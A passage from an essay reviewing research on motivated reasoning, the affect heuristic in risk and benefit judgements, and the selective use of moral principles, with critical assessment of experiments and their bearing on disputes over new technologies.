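Researchers can change people's goals while keeping the information the same, rather than trying to remove the effect of prior beliefs. Druckman and McGrath describe an early experiment of this kind by Bolsen and colleagues, on a 2007 American energy law. Participants read about the law, and some also read that Democrats or Republicans had endorsed it. The researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their position on the law, which creates an accuracy goal, and others that they would have to justify their party affiliation. The endorsements had no effect on participants with the accuracy goal, but those without it supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did.

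This comes closer to showing a motive, but telling people to justify their party affiliation may have encouraged them to give survey answers that favored their party without changing what they believed. Merola agrees in a more recent conference abstract, *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, that a sound test has to manipulate people's wishes, and argues that earlier studies had not yet done so cleanly.

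Little and Nunnari used the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same final belief regardless of the order in which information arrives. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. This holds even if one piece of information changes the meaning of another, provided the person ends up with both. A motive can make the order matter, because people who learn which conclusion they want before they read the evidence can pay less attention to the unwelcome parts, while those who learn it afterwards have already read everything.

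The first of the two experiments tested party loyalty. The researchers showed 1,500 Americans six real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They could therefore name either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, or two Republican supporters and two Democratic opponents, without deceiving anyone. Participants also read an argument for or against each proposition, either before or after seeing the names.

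People rated arguments that fitted their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party instead of the other one raised their support for the proposition by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of reading a favourable argument instead of an unfavourable one. Although these results at first looked like strong evidence of bias, the endorsement had no greater effect when it came first, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about one point. People seem to have treated the endorsement as information about whether they would like the proposition, which is reasonable if they think their party usually supports good policies.

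In the second experiment, another 1,500 people wrote an argument for or against each of three propositions, on a randomly assigned side and with a bonus if it was persuasive. Some learned their side before they read four pieces of information about the proposition, and the others learned it afterwards. At the end, all participants said how likely they would be to vote for the proposition. Among people who learned their side after reading, those who argued in favour rated that likelihood about 7 points higher than those who argued against. Among people who learned it before reading, the difference was nearly 12 points.

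Writing an argument might move people's stated opinions for reasons such as a wish to seem consistent, but both groups wrote one. The additional difference of almost 5 points depends on when they learned their side, which suggests that knowing their side affected how they took in the information. Their views also began to separate while they were still reading, although that analysis was not planned in advance. The evidence that people better remembered information that helped their side was weak.

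Thaler found political motives where this first experiment found none, but the results are compatible because Thaler asked about subjects on which the American parties already disagreed, while Little and Nunnari needed ballot propositions without a clear party line. Many new technologies also lack a clear party line at first. If the results carry over to them, most of the public may be reading the early evidence fairly honestly, and motivated reasoning may be more common among people who regularly argue about these technologies. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists are likewise more susceptible than ordinary voters.

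### Whether trust can itself be motivated

The innocent explanation of A and B's disagreement assumes that B trusts the study less than A does, but does not explain why. B may know that these researchers have often been wrong. B may also trust the study less because its conclusion was unwelcome. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* formally models this second possibility, with people who want to reach one conclusion also distorting the beliefs that bear on it. For example, someone who wants to think well of a politician may come to believe that a critical newspaper is biased. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) also models people whose preferences change how informative they think the evidence is.

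If trust can vary in this way, almost any reaction to a study can fit Bayes' rule, given suitable numbers. The rule excludes some reactions only if the numbers are fixed before the result is known. A's figures imply that a finding of "dangerous" from the same study would have lowered A's belief from 0.80 to 0.33. If A would instead have found fault with the methods and stayed near 0.80, A's trust depended on the answer. The figures also imply that B should take a warning from these researchers more seriously than a reassurance, since they would seldom give a warning. A Bayesian cannot expect to become more confident in a belief whichever way the study turns out.

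A prior belief may not be neutral even if people apply it consistently. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people choose which sources to trust, so the evidence behind their prior beliefs may already be one-sided. Some philosophers and psychologists still consider it rational to examine a surprising claim more critically. Others hold that people should judge a study's quality regardless of whether they like its result. Experiments can show which of these standards people follow, but not which they ought to follow.

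Hutmacher and colleagues think biased judgements probably come from prior beliefs and directional goals together. They warn researchers against both assuming a motive without demonstrating it and ignoring the possibility of one. They also note that many studies never establish what an unbiased answer would be. For example, if participants rate the strength of an argument from one to seven, nobody can say which number is correct.

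### What a study must do to show a motive

To show that a motive affected how people read evidence, researchers have to vary the motive at random while giving everyone the same information. They also have to state beforehand what readers without the motive would do. Thaler predicted that such readers would trust both messages equally, and Little and Nunnari made a prediction about the order of information. The motive then has to change how people handle the evidence, because a change in their final opinion might only mean that they learned something from an endorsement. People sometimes say things they do not believe, so rewarding accurate answers helps when there is a fact to check and participants have no outside stake in it.

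The experiments on nanotechnology, AI and citrus spraying don't meet this standard, because none of them varied people's motives separately from their prior beliefs or their trust in the source. They do show that people's outlook affects how they respond to information about a technology, and motive is plausibly part of the reason.

A stronger test could use a case like the gene-edited wheat. Researchers would randomly assign people to argue for or against approving it and give everyone the same field-trial results. Half would learn their side before reading the results and half afterwards. Before seeing the results, everyone would say how much they trusted the trial's methods. If the people who knew their side in advance ended up further apart than the others, differences in prior belief would be a poor explanation, because random assignment would have spread those differences evenly across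 the groups.

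## How judgements of risk, benefit and morality are brought into line

Applying precaution or cost-benefit analysis to a technology requires some facts about its harms and benefits. When the technology is new, people mostly have to estimate these, and their estimates are more closely linked than is justified. Someone who thinks a technology is dangerous usually also thinks it has little use, and may think it is morally wrong.

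### One feeling, two ratings

Surveys have long found that people rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the opposite. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that in reality, riskier things should, if anything, be more beneficial, because a society is likely to ban something that is dangerous and nearly useless, while very useful things may be safe or dangerous.

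In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to rate it as both safer and more beneficial. One explanation is the affect heuristic, which means judging both the risks and the benefits of a thing from one overall feeling about it. But those people might instead have weighed the pros and cons carefully, decided whether the activity was good on balance, and answered both questions with that verdict.

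Finucane and colleagues tested this by asking 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 activities and technologies for risk and for benefit to Australian society. About half the students had 5.2 seconds per item, with an on-screen countdown, and the others had no time limit. If the pattern came from careful weighing, time pressure should have weakened it.

The table gives the correlation across students between the risk and benefit ratings of each item. A correlation of −1 would mean that benefit ratings fell in a perfect linear relation as risk ratings rose, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

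| Item | With time pressure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Pesticides | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| Food irradiation | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| Nuclear power | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Mobile phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Average of all 23 items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Time pressure strengthened the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit for 19 of the 23 items. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the figures for single items are rough, and the relation for nuclear power was not statistically significant even under time pressure. The result was also weaker when risk and benefit ratings were correlated across items for each student, to test whether students saw less benefit in the items they thought riskier. The average correlation was −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it, a borderline difference on a one-tailed test.

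A much larger survey casts doubt on this experiment's suggestion that the inverse relation is a habit of people in a hurry. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 Swedes about pesticides, food additives, vaccination and two uses of gene technology. They expected people who enjoy thinking to be better at judging harm and benefit separately. However, the correlation between the perceived harm and benefit of genetic plant breeding to humans was −0.51 among those who most enjoyed thinking and +0.36 among those who enjoyed it least. The other technologies showed the same pattern.

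The positive correlations probably don't mean that the second group judged more carefully. Its average ratings were all close to 7 on an 11-point scale, for both harm and benefit, and for both vaccines and pesticides. Some of these people may have marked the same part of the scale throughout, which would by itself produce a positive correlation. The negative correlation among the keen thinkers is harder to dismiss. People who enjoy thinking can evidently still see a technology as good or bad all round, though some of them may have reached that view by studying the subject.

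### Changing one rating by giving information about the other

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues tried to change people's overall feeling directly. They had 219 University of Oregon students rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rate them again. Each group's texts covered only risks or only benefits, and stressed that these were either high or low.

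The low-risk text on nuclear power described close federal supervision and a good safety record. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not argue that nuclear power had any benefits.

Across the three technologies and four kinds of text, the average for the rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction in ten cases out of twelve. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives. Individual students' ratings were less predictable. The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 23 per cent and did not change in the rest.

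Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, ran a preregistered replication with the same texts on 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same pattern with one clear gap:

| What the text stressed | Rating it did not address | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
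| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The low-benefit texts persuaded people that the technologies were less useful, but not that they were riskier. Opponents who warn of a danger therefore also make a technology look less useful, but arguing that nobody needs it does not seem to make it look more dangerous. Supporters make it look both safer and more useful whether they advertise its safety or its usefulness.

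Efendić and colleagues suggest that news about risk may provoke stronger feelings than news about a lack of benefit. That remains a guess, because neither experiment showed that feelings caused the changes in judgement. The experiments did show that information about one attribute changes judgements of the other, as the affect heuristic predicts, but other mental processes could have the same result. For example, a reassuring text might make reassuring facts of all kinds easier to recall.

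### Whether the inference is reasonable

Good technologies tend to survive, so anything still in use is probably both useful and fairly safe, but this does not justify the inference these participants made. Suppose that inventors produce equal numbers of four kinds of technology: useful and safe, useful and dangerous, useless and safe, and useless and dangerous. If society bans the last kind, one in three of the remaining technologies is dangerous. Learning that one of these is useful raises the chance that it is dangerous to one in two, and learning that it is useless lowers the chance to zero.

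If technologies survive only when their benefits justify their risks, people would have a reason to infer more danger from more benefit, but they inferred less. Survival may still help to explain the low-benefit result, as Efendić and colleagues also suggest. A reader who learns that a technology has little use may dislike it more and so judge it riskier, but may also reason that nobody would tolerate it if it were very dangerous. These two effects could cancel out.

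It can be reasonable to infer that a technology is safe because it is useful, or the reverse, since a competent maker may produce things that are both. This reasoning hardly applies to the text on the benefits of nuclear power, which discussed oil imports and growing demand for electricity but contained no information about how well anyone runs a reactor.

The wording of the questions is a better defence of the participants' ratings. The American participants rated the benefit of each technology to society as a whole, and a power station that poisons its neighbours does benefit society less. They may also have taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", and so answered nearly the same question twice. If so, their views on particular facts, such as how many people a technology kills each year, might be sounder than their ratings. Much public argument about technology also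 uses words like "risky" and "beneficial", so the same confusion could arise there.

### Wrong acts and bad results

Moral views can influence factual beliefs in a similar way. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often change what they believe about an act's consequences to avoid the conflict of thinking that it is wrong in itself but would do a great deal of good. A person could hold both beliefs without contradiction.

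A later chapter by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, describes how Liu and Ditto surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching school pupils about condoms. People first said how right or wrong each was regardless of its consequences, for example whether the death penalty would be wrong even if it prevented violent crime. They then estimated the harms and benefits. On all four issues, the more wrong people thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. Even in the philosophers' case of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, people who thought the push was wrong also thought it less likely to stop the trolley and more painful for the man.

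The survey results are only correlations, and they could easily arise without motivated reasoning, because many people think acts are wrong when they cause harm. Someone who opposes the death penalty because they believe it kills innocent people and deters nobody is drawing a moral conclusion from factual beliefs. The survey asked people to set consequences aside, but probably not everyone can.

Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment in which participants gave their moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after reading an essay that argued it was either right or wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned costs or benefits. The essays changed people's moral views, and with them their factual beliefs. Those who read that capital punishment was wrong came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people, while those who read the opposite essay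 moved the other way.

This is good evidence that a moral argument can change factual beliefs. The essays explicitly argued from something other than harm, and the claim that the state has no right to kill is no evidence about whether executions deter murderers. This counts against a possible defence of the participants, that moral rules mostly forbid harmful acts and so learning that an act is wrong is some evidence that it is harmful. The experiment's main weakness is that it covered only one issue, and Liu and colleagues call for experiments on more. Stem cell research was the only technology in the survey, and the evidence there is correlational.

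Moral and factual beliefs were more closely linked among people with stronger moral convictions, people who thought they knew more about the issue, and, by a modest margin, conservatives. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a commentary on the research, stresses that liberals showed the link too. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use the term "factualization" for building factual justifications for moral views. They treat it as one stage in how Americans on the left and right come to believe different facts.

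### Reminding people of their values

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, tested whether merely thinking about a value changes factual beliefs. In an American online experiment, 375 people rated how likely six factual claims were to be true. Another 385 rated the same claims after saying how far they agreed with six related value statements. One value statement was that people should be free to migrate between countries, and the related factual claim was that all countries benefit economically from the free movement of labour. The other topics were eating animals, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage.

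On average, the value questions made no significant difference to factual beliefs, but they pushed the political left and right in opposite directions. The gap between the two sides was about 0.27 points on a five-point scale without the questions and 0.47 points with them. People with the most extreme politics seemed to move furthest.

The experiment largely avoids the problem of prior beliefs and trust in sources, because participants learned nothing new about migration or abortion. Someone who updates only on evidence should not change their mind about a fact after being asked about their values. The value questions may have brought to mind facts that suited participants' values, as Kunda's account suggests. They may also have reminded participants of their political camp, and Barron and colleagues think conformity with that camp is the more likely cause.

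Participants earned nothing for accuracy, however, so some may have been expressing loyalty instead of reporting what they believed. The researchers had predicted the wider gap but had not specified in advance the exact analysis they used to find it, and two related predictions failed. None of the six topics was a technology.

Some participants knew, while giving their answers, that they would soon be able to split three dollars between themselves and a charity connected with each issue. They could have justified keeping the money by doubting the facts behind the charity's cause, but on average their beliefs and values did not change. People also did not report more polarised beliefs when another participant would see their answers before deciding what to donate. This suggests that values can distort beliefs where a small financial gain does not, although three dollars is a poor model of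 a firm's interest in selling its product.

The experiment did not test whether factual beliefs influence values in turn. In a draft of the paper, Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) noted that in a rational model, beliefs would influence values and party preferences, but not the reverse. Influence probably runs both ways. Liu and colleagues review experiments in which people judged the morality of identical acts differently depending on how much damage the acts happened to do. They think people adjust both their factual and moral beliefs until the two fit. If so, we can't tell from a strong correlation between someone's factual and moral beliefs which came first.

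### Doubting a problem because of its solution

Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed in *Solution Aversion* that people doubt a problem when they dislike the solutions others propose. In Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Campbell said that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

In one of their four studies, people read about climate change and a possible solution. When the solution was taxes or government regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans agreed that the world would warm as much as climate scientists expect, according to the science news site IFLScience. When it was new technology promoted through the free market, 55 per cent agreed. Another study found a similar reaction on the left, where supporters of gun control became more sceptical about a crime problem when its solution conflicted with their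 views.

The large difference among Republicans is striking because the amount of warming does not depend on which policy someone recommends. Distrust of the source could still explain the difference without motivated reasoning, since readers may think a writer who also calls for regulation has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

Solution aversion could affect either side of a dispute over technology. The agronomist in the wheat example might find it hard to believe that the plant crosses with wild grasses, because the remedy is a two-year delay. A committed opponent of nuclear power might resist evidence of a coming electricity shortage if everyone who mentions it wants to build reactors. However fairly these people applied a principle, they would be applying it to a distorted view of the facts.

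### Bias that people approve of

Kunda assumed that motivated reasoners believe they are objective. But research by Cusimano and Lombrozo suggests that people sometimes think moral considerations should affect their beliefs, and know that they do.

In the first experiment of Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, 839 people each read one of six everyday stories. In one, a newly married man learns that 70 per cent of marriages like his end in divorce. Participants estimated what a perfectly impartial AI would conclude from everything he knew, and then said what he ought to believe. On average, they thought the most accurate estimate of the marriage's chance of lasting was 49 per cent, but that he ought to believe it was 68 per cent. Across all the stories, 53 per cent of participants recommended a more optimistic belief than the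 one they considered most accurate. Participants had also marked the range of beliefs that the evidence allowed, and 17 per cent recommended a belief outside their own range.

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked 347 people about their own beliefs on topics that included God, free will and the safety of genetically modified food. People believed 17 per cent of the claims that they thought their evidence did not favour. The figure was 43 per cent for the one-fifth of claims they considered most morally valuable to believe, and they generally felt justified in believing them. Common examples of such beliefs were that God exists, that people have free will, that animals suffer as humans do and that the police are biased against minorities. Genetically modified food was not among them, so this is only indirect evidence about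 technology.

Another experiment used two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants that had very similar methods. One found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white people, and the other found no difference. Participants were more sceptical of the first study, recognised that morality had influenced them, and approved of reasoning that way.

Some of this is defensible. If wrongly believing something would hurt people, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before accepting it. The ecologist in the wheat example reasons similarly when she asks for field trials because nobody could take back an escaped gene. But her reason is about what to do while the answer is uncertain, so she can ask for the trials and still admit that the wheat is probably harmless. If she came to think an escape was likely because it would be so bad, she would be changing her estimate of a fact to suit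 her caution.

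## How people choose a moral principle to fit the case

Two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether to allow it, because one is a consequentialist, who judges it only by its consequences, and the other is a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. If people choose between these principles to suit a verdict they already favour, we should expect them to argue like consequentialists in some cases and deontologists in others, even when the cases differ only in whom the verdict would hurt.

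Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested this prediction on Americans. To find a difference between cases that people agree should not matter, they first asked 238 Californian students which facts about a victim should influence a decision to harm that person for a greater good. Most said that race (87 per cent), nationality (87 per cent) and birthday (92 per cent) were irrelevant, whereas 62 per cent thought age was relevant. Answers did not vary reliably with the students' politics.

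### Chip and Tyrone

In the first study, 88 students read about a man who throws a large bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half of them, the bystander was called Tyrone Payton and the people in the bus were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was Chip Ellsworth III and the people in the bus belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers never mentioned race, but expected readers to infer it from the names.

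Participants then answered five questions on seven-point scales. Two were about the act itself, such as whether it was justified, and three were about general rules, such as whether it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. The researchers combined the answers into a single score, with higher scores meaning stronger support for consequentialism.

Liberals approved more of sacrificing Chip than of sacrificing Tyrone. Participants further to the right gave much the same answers for both, but many of them were probably moderates because the sample leaned left. Uhlmann and colleagues think liberals were reluctant to approve of sacrificing Tyrone because they strongly dislike prejudice against Black people.

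The two versions also differed in who was saved, so the researchers ran a second study in which only the victim's name changed. Its 176 participants read about someone deciding whether to throw a badly injured man, who would die anyway, off an overcrowded lifeboat to stop it from sinking. Liberals again supported consequentialism more when the man was named Chip. Of the 80 participants recruited in a public place, 92 per cent said they would have answered the same way if the man's race had been different.

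The combined score makes these results hard to interpret. A liberal who disapproved of sacrificing Tyrone would have received a lower score even if their general views never changed. The answers to the different questions were closely related, but the evidence that people changed their verdicts is more direct than the evidence that they changed their principles. The names may have suggested class as well as race. Some liberals may have had less sympathy for "Chip Ellsworth III" because he sounds like someone from a rich family.

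### What people did when they saw both cases

These liberals might have openly believed that a Black man's life deserved more protection, perhaps because of past injustice. If so, they would have been consistently applying a principle about race. To test this, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both versions of the trolley case, one after the other on separate pages, and varied which came first. The table shows their average support for consequentialism, where 0 is the average of the whole sample.

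| Participants | Order of cases | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Tyrone, then Chip | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Liberals | Chip, then Tyrone | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Conservatives | Tyrone, then Chip | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Conservatives | Chip, then Tyrone | −0.18 | −0.10 |

Participants gave almost the same answer the second time. The correlation between their two scores was 0.98, and 24 of the 38 gave identical scores. Liberals who had read about Chip first were relatively willing to sacrifice Tyrone as well, and liberals who had read about Tyrone first also objected to sacrificing Chip. When the researchers asked whether race should affect such decisions, every participant wrote that it should not.

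This suggests that the participants were sincere. They treated their principle as a general rule and followed it even when it led to a verdict that people like them tended to resist when they saw that case first. They apparently did not know the victim's name had influenced them, which fits Kunda's view that motivated reasoners believe they are being objective. The agronomist in the wheat example, who never compared her two decisions, could be just as sincere.

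However, consistency is only moderate evidence of sincerity. The two cases were nearly identical and a page apart, so anyone who wanted to look fair would have repeated their first answer. Consistency also did not remove the bias. Liberals carried their first verdict over to the second case, so whichever name they saw first influenced both verdicts. A person can therefore pass a consistency check by extending a biased judgement to every similar case.

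The evidence that the first name mattered in this study is also weaker than it looks. The reported test has 68 degrees of freedom, which is too many for a comparison between 38 people. Counting each person's two answers as separate evidence would give that number. Since the two answers were almost the same, counting each person once would roughly halve the test statistic, from 4.82 to about 2.4, and the effect would no longer be significant. The finding that people stuck to their first answer does not depend on this test.

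### Civilian deaths in Iraq

Uhlmann and colleagues then looked for a case that would matter more to conservatives. Early in the Iraq War, they asked 144 students about a military attack that foreseeably but unintentionally killed civilians. In one version, American forces attacking Iraqi insurgents killed Iraqi civilians. In the other, Iraqi insurgents attacking American forces killed American civilians. Conservatives supported consequentialism more when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American. Liberals showed no reliable difference.

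The study shows that the effect is not limited to liberals, but it varied both the attacker and the victims between the two cases. Many people think that whether a war is just affects which of its side effects are acceptable. So a conservative who believed that the American cause was just and the insurgents' was not could have judged the two attacks differently without caring about the victims' nationality.

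In the last study, the researchers tried to change what people wanted instead of relying on their existing politics. They asked 92 students to unscramble sentences. For one group, some of the sentences contained patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", and for the other, some contained words about multiculturalism, such as "diversity" and "equal". Each student then read one of the two Iraq stories. When the civilians killed in the story were Iraqi, students who had seen the patriotic words averaged 4.17 on the seven-point scale of support for consequentialism, compared with 3.59 for those who had seen the multicultural words. When the civilians killed were American, the two groups did not differ reliably.

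This design comes closest to showing that a motive caused the change, because the researchers assigned the words at random. But the difference among readers of the Iraqi version comes from only 43 people, and the overall result barely reached statistical significance. The method, called priming, has also lost much of its credibility since 2009. The sentence task was popular partly because of a 1996 experiment by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, and other laboratories later failed to reproduce that experiment's best-known result.

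All five studies were small, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of any of them. *Revisiting External Validity* reports four studies that support two complaints about using trolley cases in experiments, that different versions usually vary in several ways at once and that the stories often seem unrealistic. None of the cases in the original five studies concerned a technology. They make it plausible that an opponent of nuclear power might object to imposing any risk on people without their consent, but forget this objection when discussing wind turbines. They do not show how often this happens.

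### Whether philosophers hold their principles more firmly

People can look inconsistent when they are following a more detailed principle. Uhlmann and colleagues mention American conservatives who opposed destroying embryos for research that might save lives, but accepted civilian deaths in Iraq for a greater good. These conservatives could appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen but unintended side effect. Researchers destroy embryos as a means, while the civilian deaths were a side effect. The doctrine is centuries old and has many serious defenders, so holding both views is not inconsistent in itself. It would be motivated reasoning if people adopted the doctrine after judging the cases, to justify their verdicts, rather than before.

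Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this on professional philosophers, who should know such principles well. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, some philosophers had dismissed earlier experiments on moral judgement because the participants were laypeople. Participants in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment read two trolley cases, in which you can save five people from a runaway boxcar either by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person, or by pushing a man in front of it. People who read the switch case first tend to accept the switch and then condemn the push. People who read the push case first tend to condemn the push and then judge the switch more harshly too, so they see less difference between the cases. The doctrine of double effect explains why the cases would differ, so it is more useful to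 someone who thinks they do.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, describes an experiment in which participants read the same moral cases in different orders. They then said whether using one person's death as a means of saving others was better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse. Among philosophers, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine if they had read the switch case first, but only 46 per cent if they had read the push case first. Participants also read a pair of cases about moral luck, such as two drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody. When the order of both pairs encouraged philosophers to see differences, 70 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when the order of both discouraged it. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialism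 or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers' skill in such cases seems to lie less in applying principles consistently than in finding principles to justify verdicts they reached the same way everyone else does. The order of the cases changed philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck, but not on one about the difference between acts and omissions.

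In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to repeat the result with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. The order of the cases again changed how philosophers judged them. Philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected. Half the participants were told to reflect on each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce the effect either.

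However, the effect on the principle disappeared. Among philosophers who read the switch case first, 59 per cent supported the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62 per cent of those who read it second. The margin of error excluded a shift as large as the original 16 points. The new experiment differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers unfamiliar with this research took part under conditions close to the original, too few to settle whether the first result was a fluke. But that result is no longer reliable evidence that philosophers generally change their principles to fit their verdicts.

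The new data also included some evidence that people chose principles to fit their verdicts. For half the participants, the researchers replaced the push with a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor. Pushing seems worse than dropping to most people, but the doctrine of double effect treats them alike because both use the victim's death as a means. Among non-philosophers, 60 per cent of those who had read about the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read about the trapdoor. Those who had read about the push seem to have adopted the doctrine to explain a reaction that was really to the physical contact. Philosophers showed a similar but non-significant difference.

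These experiments are not clear evidence of motivated reasoning, because the participants had no obvious reason to want one verdict over another, and the order of the two stories did not give them one. The experiments do suggest that people sometimes find a principle after reaching a verdict, whatever led them to it. When people reach a verdict because they want it, as may have happened with Chip and Tyrone, the same process would produce a principle that supports the verdict they wanted.

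### Methods of reading a constitution

American judges and politicians argue about a similar choice, between two ways of interpreting the Constitution. Under originalism, courts give it the meaning it had when it was written, while under living constitutionalism they let its meaning adapt to modern views. Each method is supposed to keep judges' policy preferences out of their rulings, but a judge who switched between them case by case could choose whichever one supported the ruling they preferred.

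*Do a Law's Policy Implications Affect Beliefs About Its Constitutionality?* (2007) describes an experiment in which law students decided whether a hypothetical law was constitutional, with an incentive to choose the ruling that had the best legal support. The legal evidence was the same for everyone, but the law raised taxes in one version and lowered them in the other. Liberal students were more likely to overturn the law when it lowered taxes, and conservative students when it raised them. The effect also appeared among students who believed that their policy preferences had not influenced them, so they misjudged their own reasoning, as did the participants who denied that race mattered.

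This is good evidence that a policy preference can change a legal conclusion while the law stays the same. It is less direct evidence about interpretive methods, since a student could use one method and still reach either ruling by reading the evidence differently. Evidence from real courts has a similar limitation. *An Original Look at Originalism* found that ideology continued to explain the decisions of US Supreme Court justices better than originalist arguments did. Lu and Chen (2025), in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, studied opinions from US appeal courts between 1891 and 2013. They found that judges' choices of which earlier cases to cite had a modest partisan slant, and that their writing had a growing one. The judges in these studies differed in many ways besides their politics, and sincere beliefs about the law may be part of why a judge became conservative or liberal.

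Most members of the public seem to hold these legal principles too loosely to be very skilled at using them selectively. *Most Americans don't actually understand the judicial philosophies they endorse* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey that asked 1,000 American adults and 483 legal professionals about their preferred method of deciding cases, and then about five hypothetical cases. The professionals' decisions matched their stated method 54 per cent of the time, and the public's 38 per cent. When the survey offered "not sure" as an answer, 44.5 per cent of the public chose it.

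People whose verdicts don't match their principles may therefore be confused rather than motivated to reach those verdicts. The same could be true of people who say they believe in precaution or in weighing costs against benefits. Some of them have probably never thought about what their principle would require in other cases.

### Haidt's claim that reasons come afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually reach moral verdicts through quick intuition, then reason mainly to justify them and to persuade others. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* calls this the "Rational Tail" view and notes that it has stronger and weaker versions. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict, and that one person's arguments can change another's intuitions.

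Uhlmann and colleagues present their results as support for Haidt. They compare moral principles to a toolbox from which people take whatever supports their intuition. The results for Chip and Tyrone fit this picture, but the results from people who saw both cases fit it less well. If people used principles only to support their intuitions, liberals who had approved of sacrificing Chip should have switched principles when they reached Tyrone. They kept to their first position, so either the principle or a wish to be consistent was stronger than the intuition.

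Liu and Ditto's experiment on capital punishment also challenges the strongest version of Haidt's theory, because an essay about whether executions are wrong in themselves changed people's moral views. Haidt can reply that the essays worked by changing intuitions, but it is then hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. The philosopher Joshua May takes the opposite position in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019), arguing that the scientific literature as a whole supports a foundational role for reasoning in moral judgement, and that psychologists have made too much of emotion.

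Haidt has also cited findings that professional ethicists do not behave detectably better than other people. This is weak support for the claim about judgement, because a philosopher might conclude from careful argument that eating meat is wrong and still eat it.

A different explanation is that people switch principles because they hold several that conflict. Bartels, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, call this "moral flexibility". People sincerely want to do the right thing, but the situation affects which of their moral beliefs they apply. Bartels and colleagues therefore warn against automatically treating inconsistency between cases as bias or hypocrisy.

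In a 1999 experiment by Ritov and Baron, a dam threatened 20 species of fish. Opening it would save them but kill two other species downstream. People who said that causing the extinction of a fish species was never acceptable, however great the benefits, were less willing than others to open the dam. They seemed to be following a rule regardless of its consequences. But when Bartels and Medin (2007) asked people how they would decide as the number of species lost downstream increased, those with strong moral convictions paid more attention to the numbers than others did. Whether they looked like deontologists or consequentialists depended on the form of the question, although the interests at stake were the same. An engineer and an environmental campaigner arguing about a real dam may therefore use different principles partly because one has read a table of losses and the other has answered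 a yes-or-no question about destroying a river.

### Revising a principle to fit a firm judgement

People can also have a good reason to change a principle after judging a case. The philosopher John Rawls used the name "reflective equilibrium" for a method in which a person works back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising either one when they conflict, until they fit together. Few moral philosophers would accept a principle that required something they were certain was monstrous, however attractive the principle sounded in general terms.

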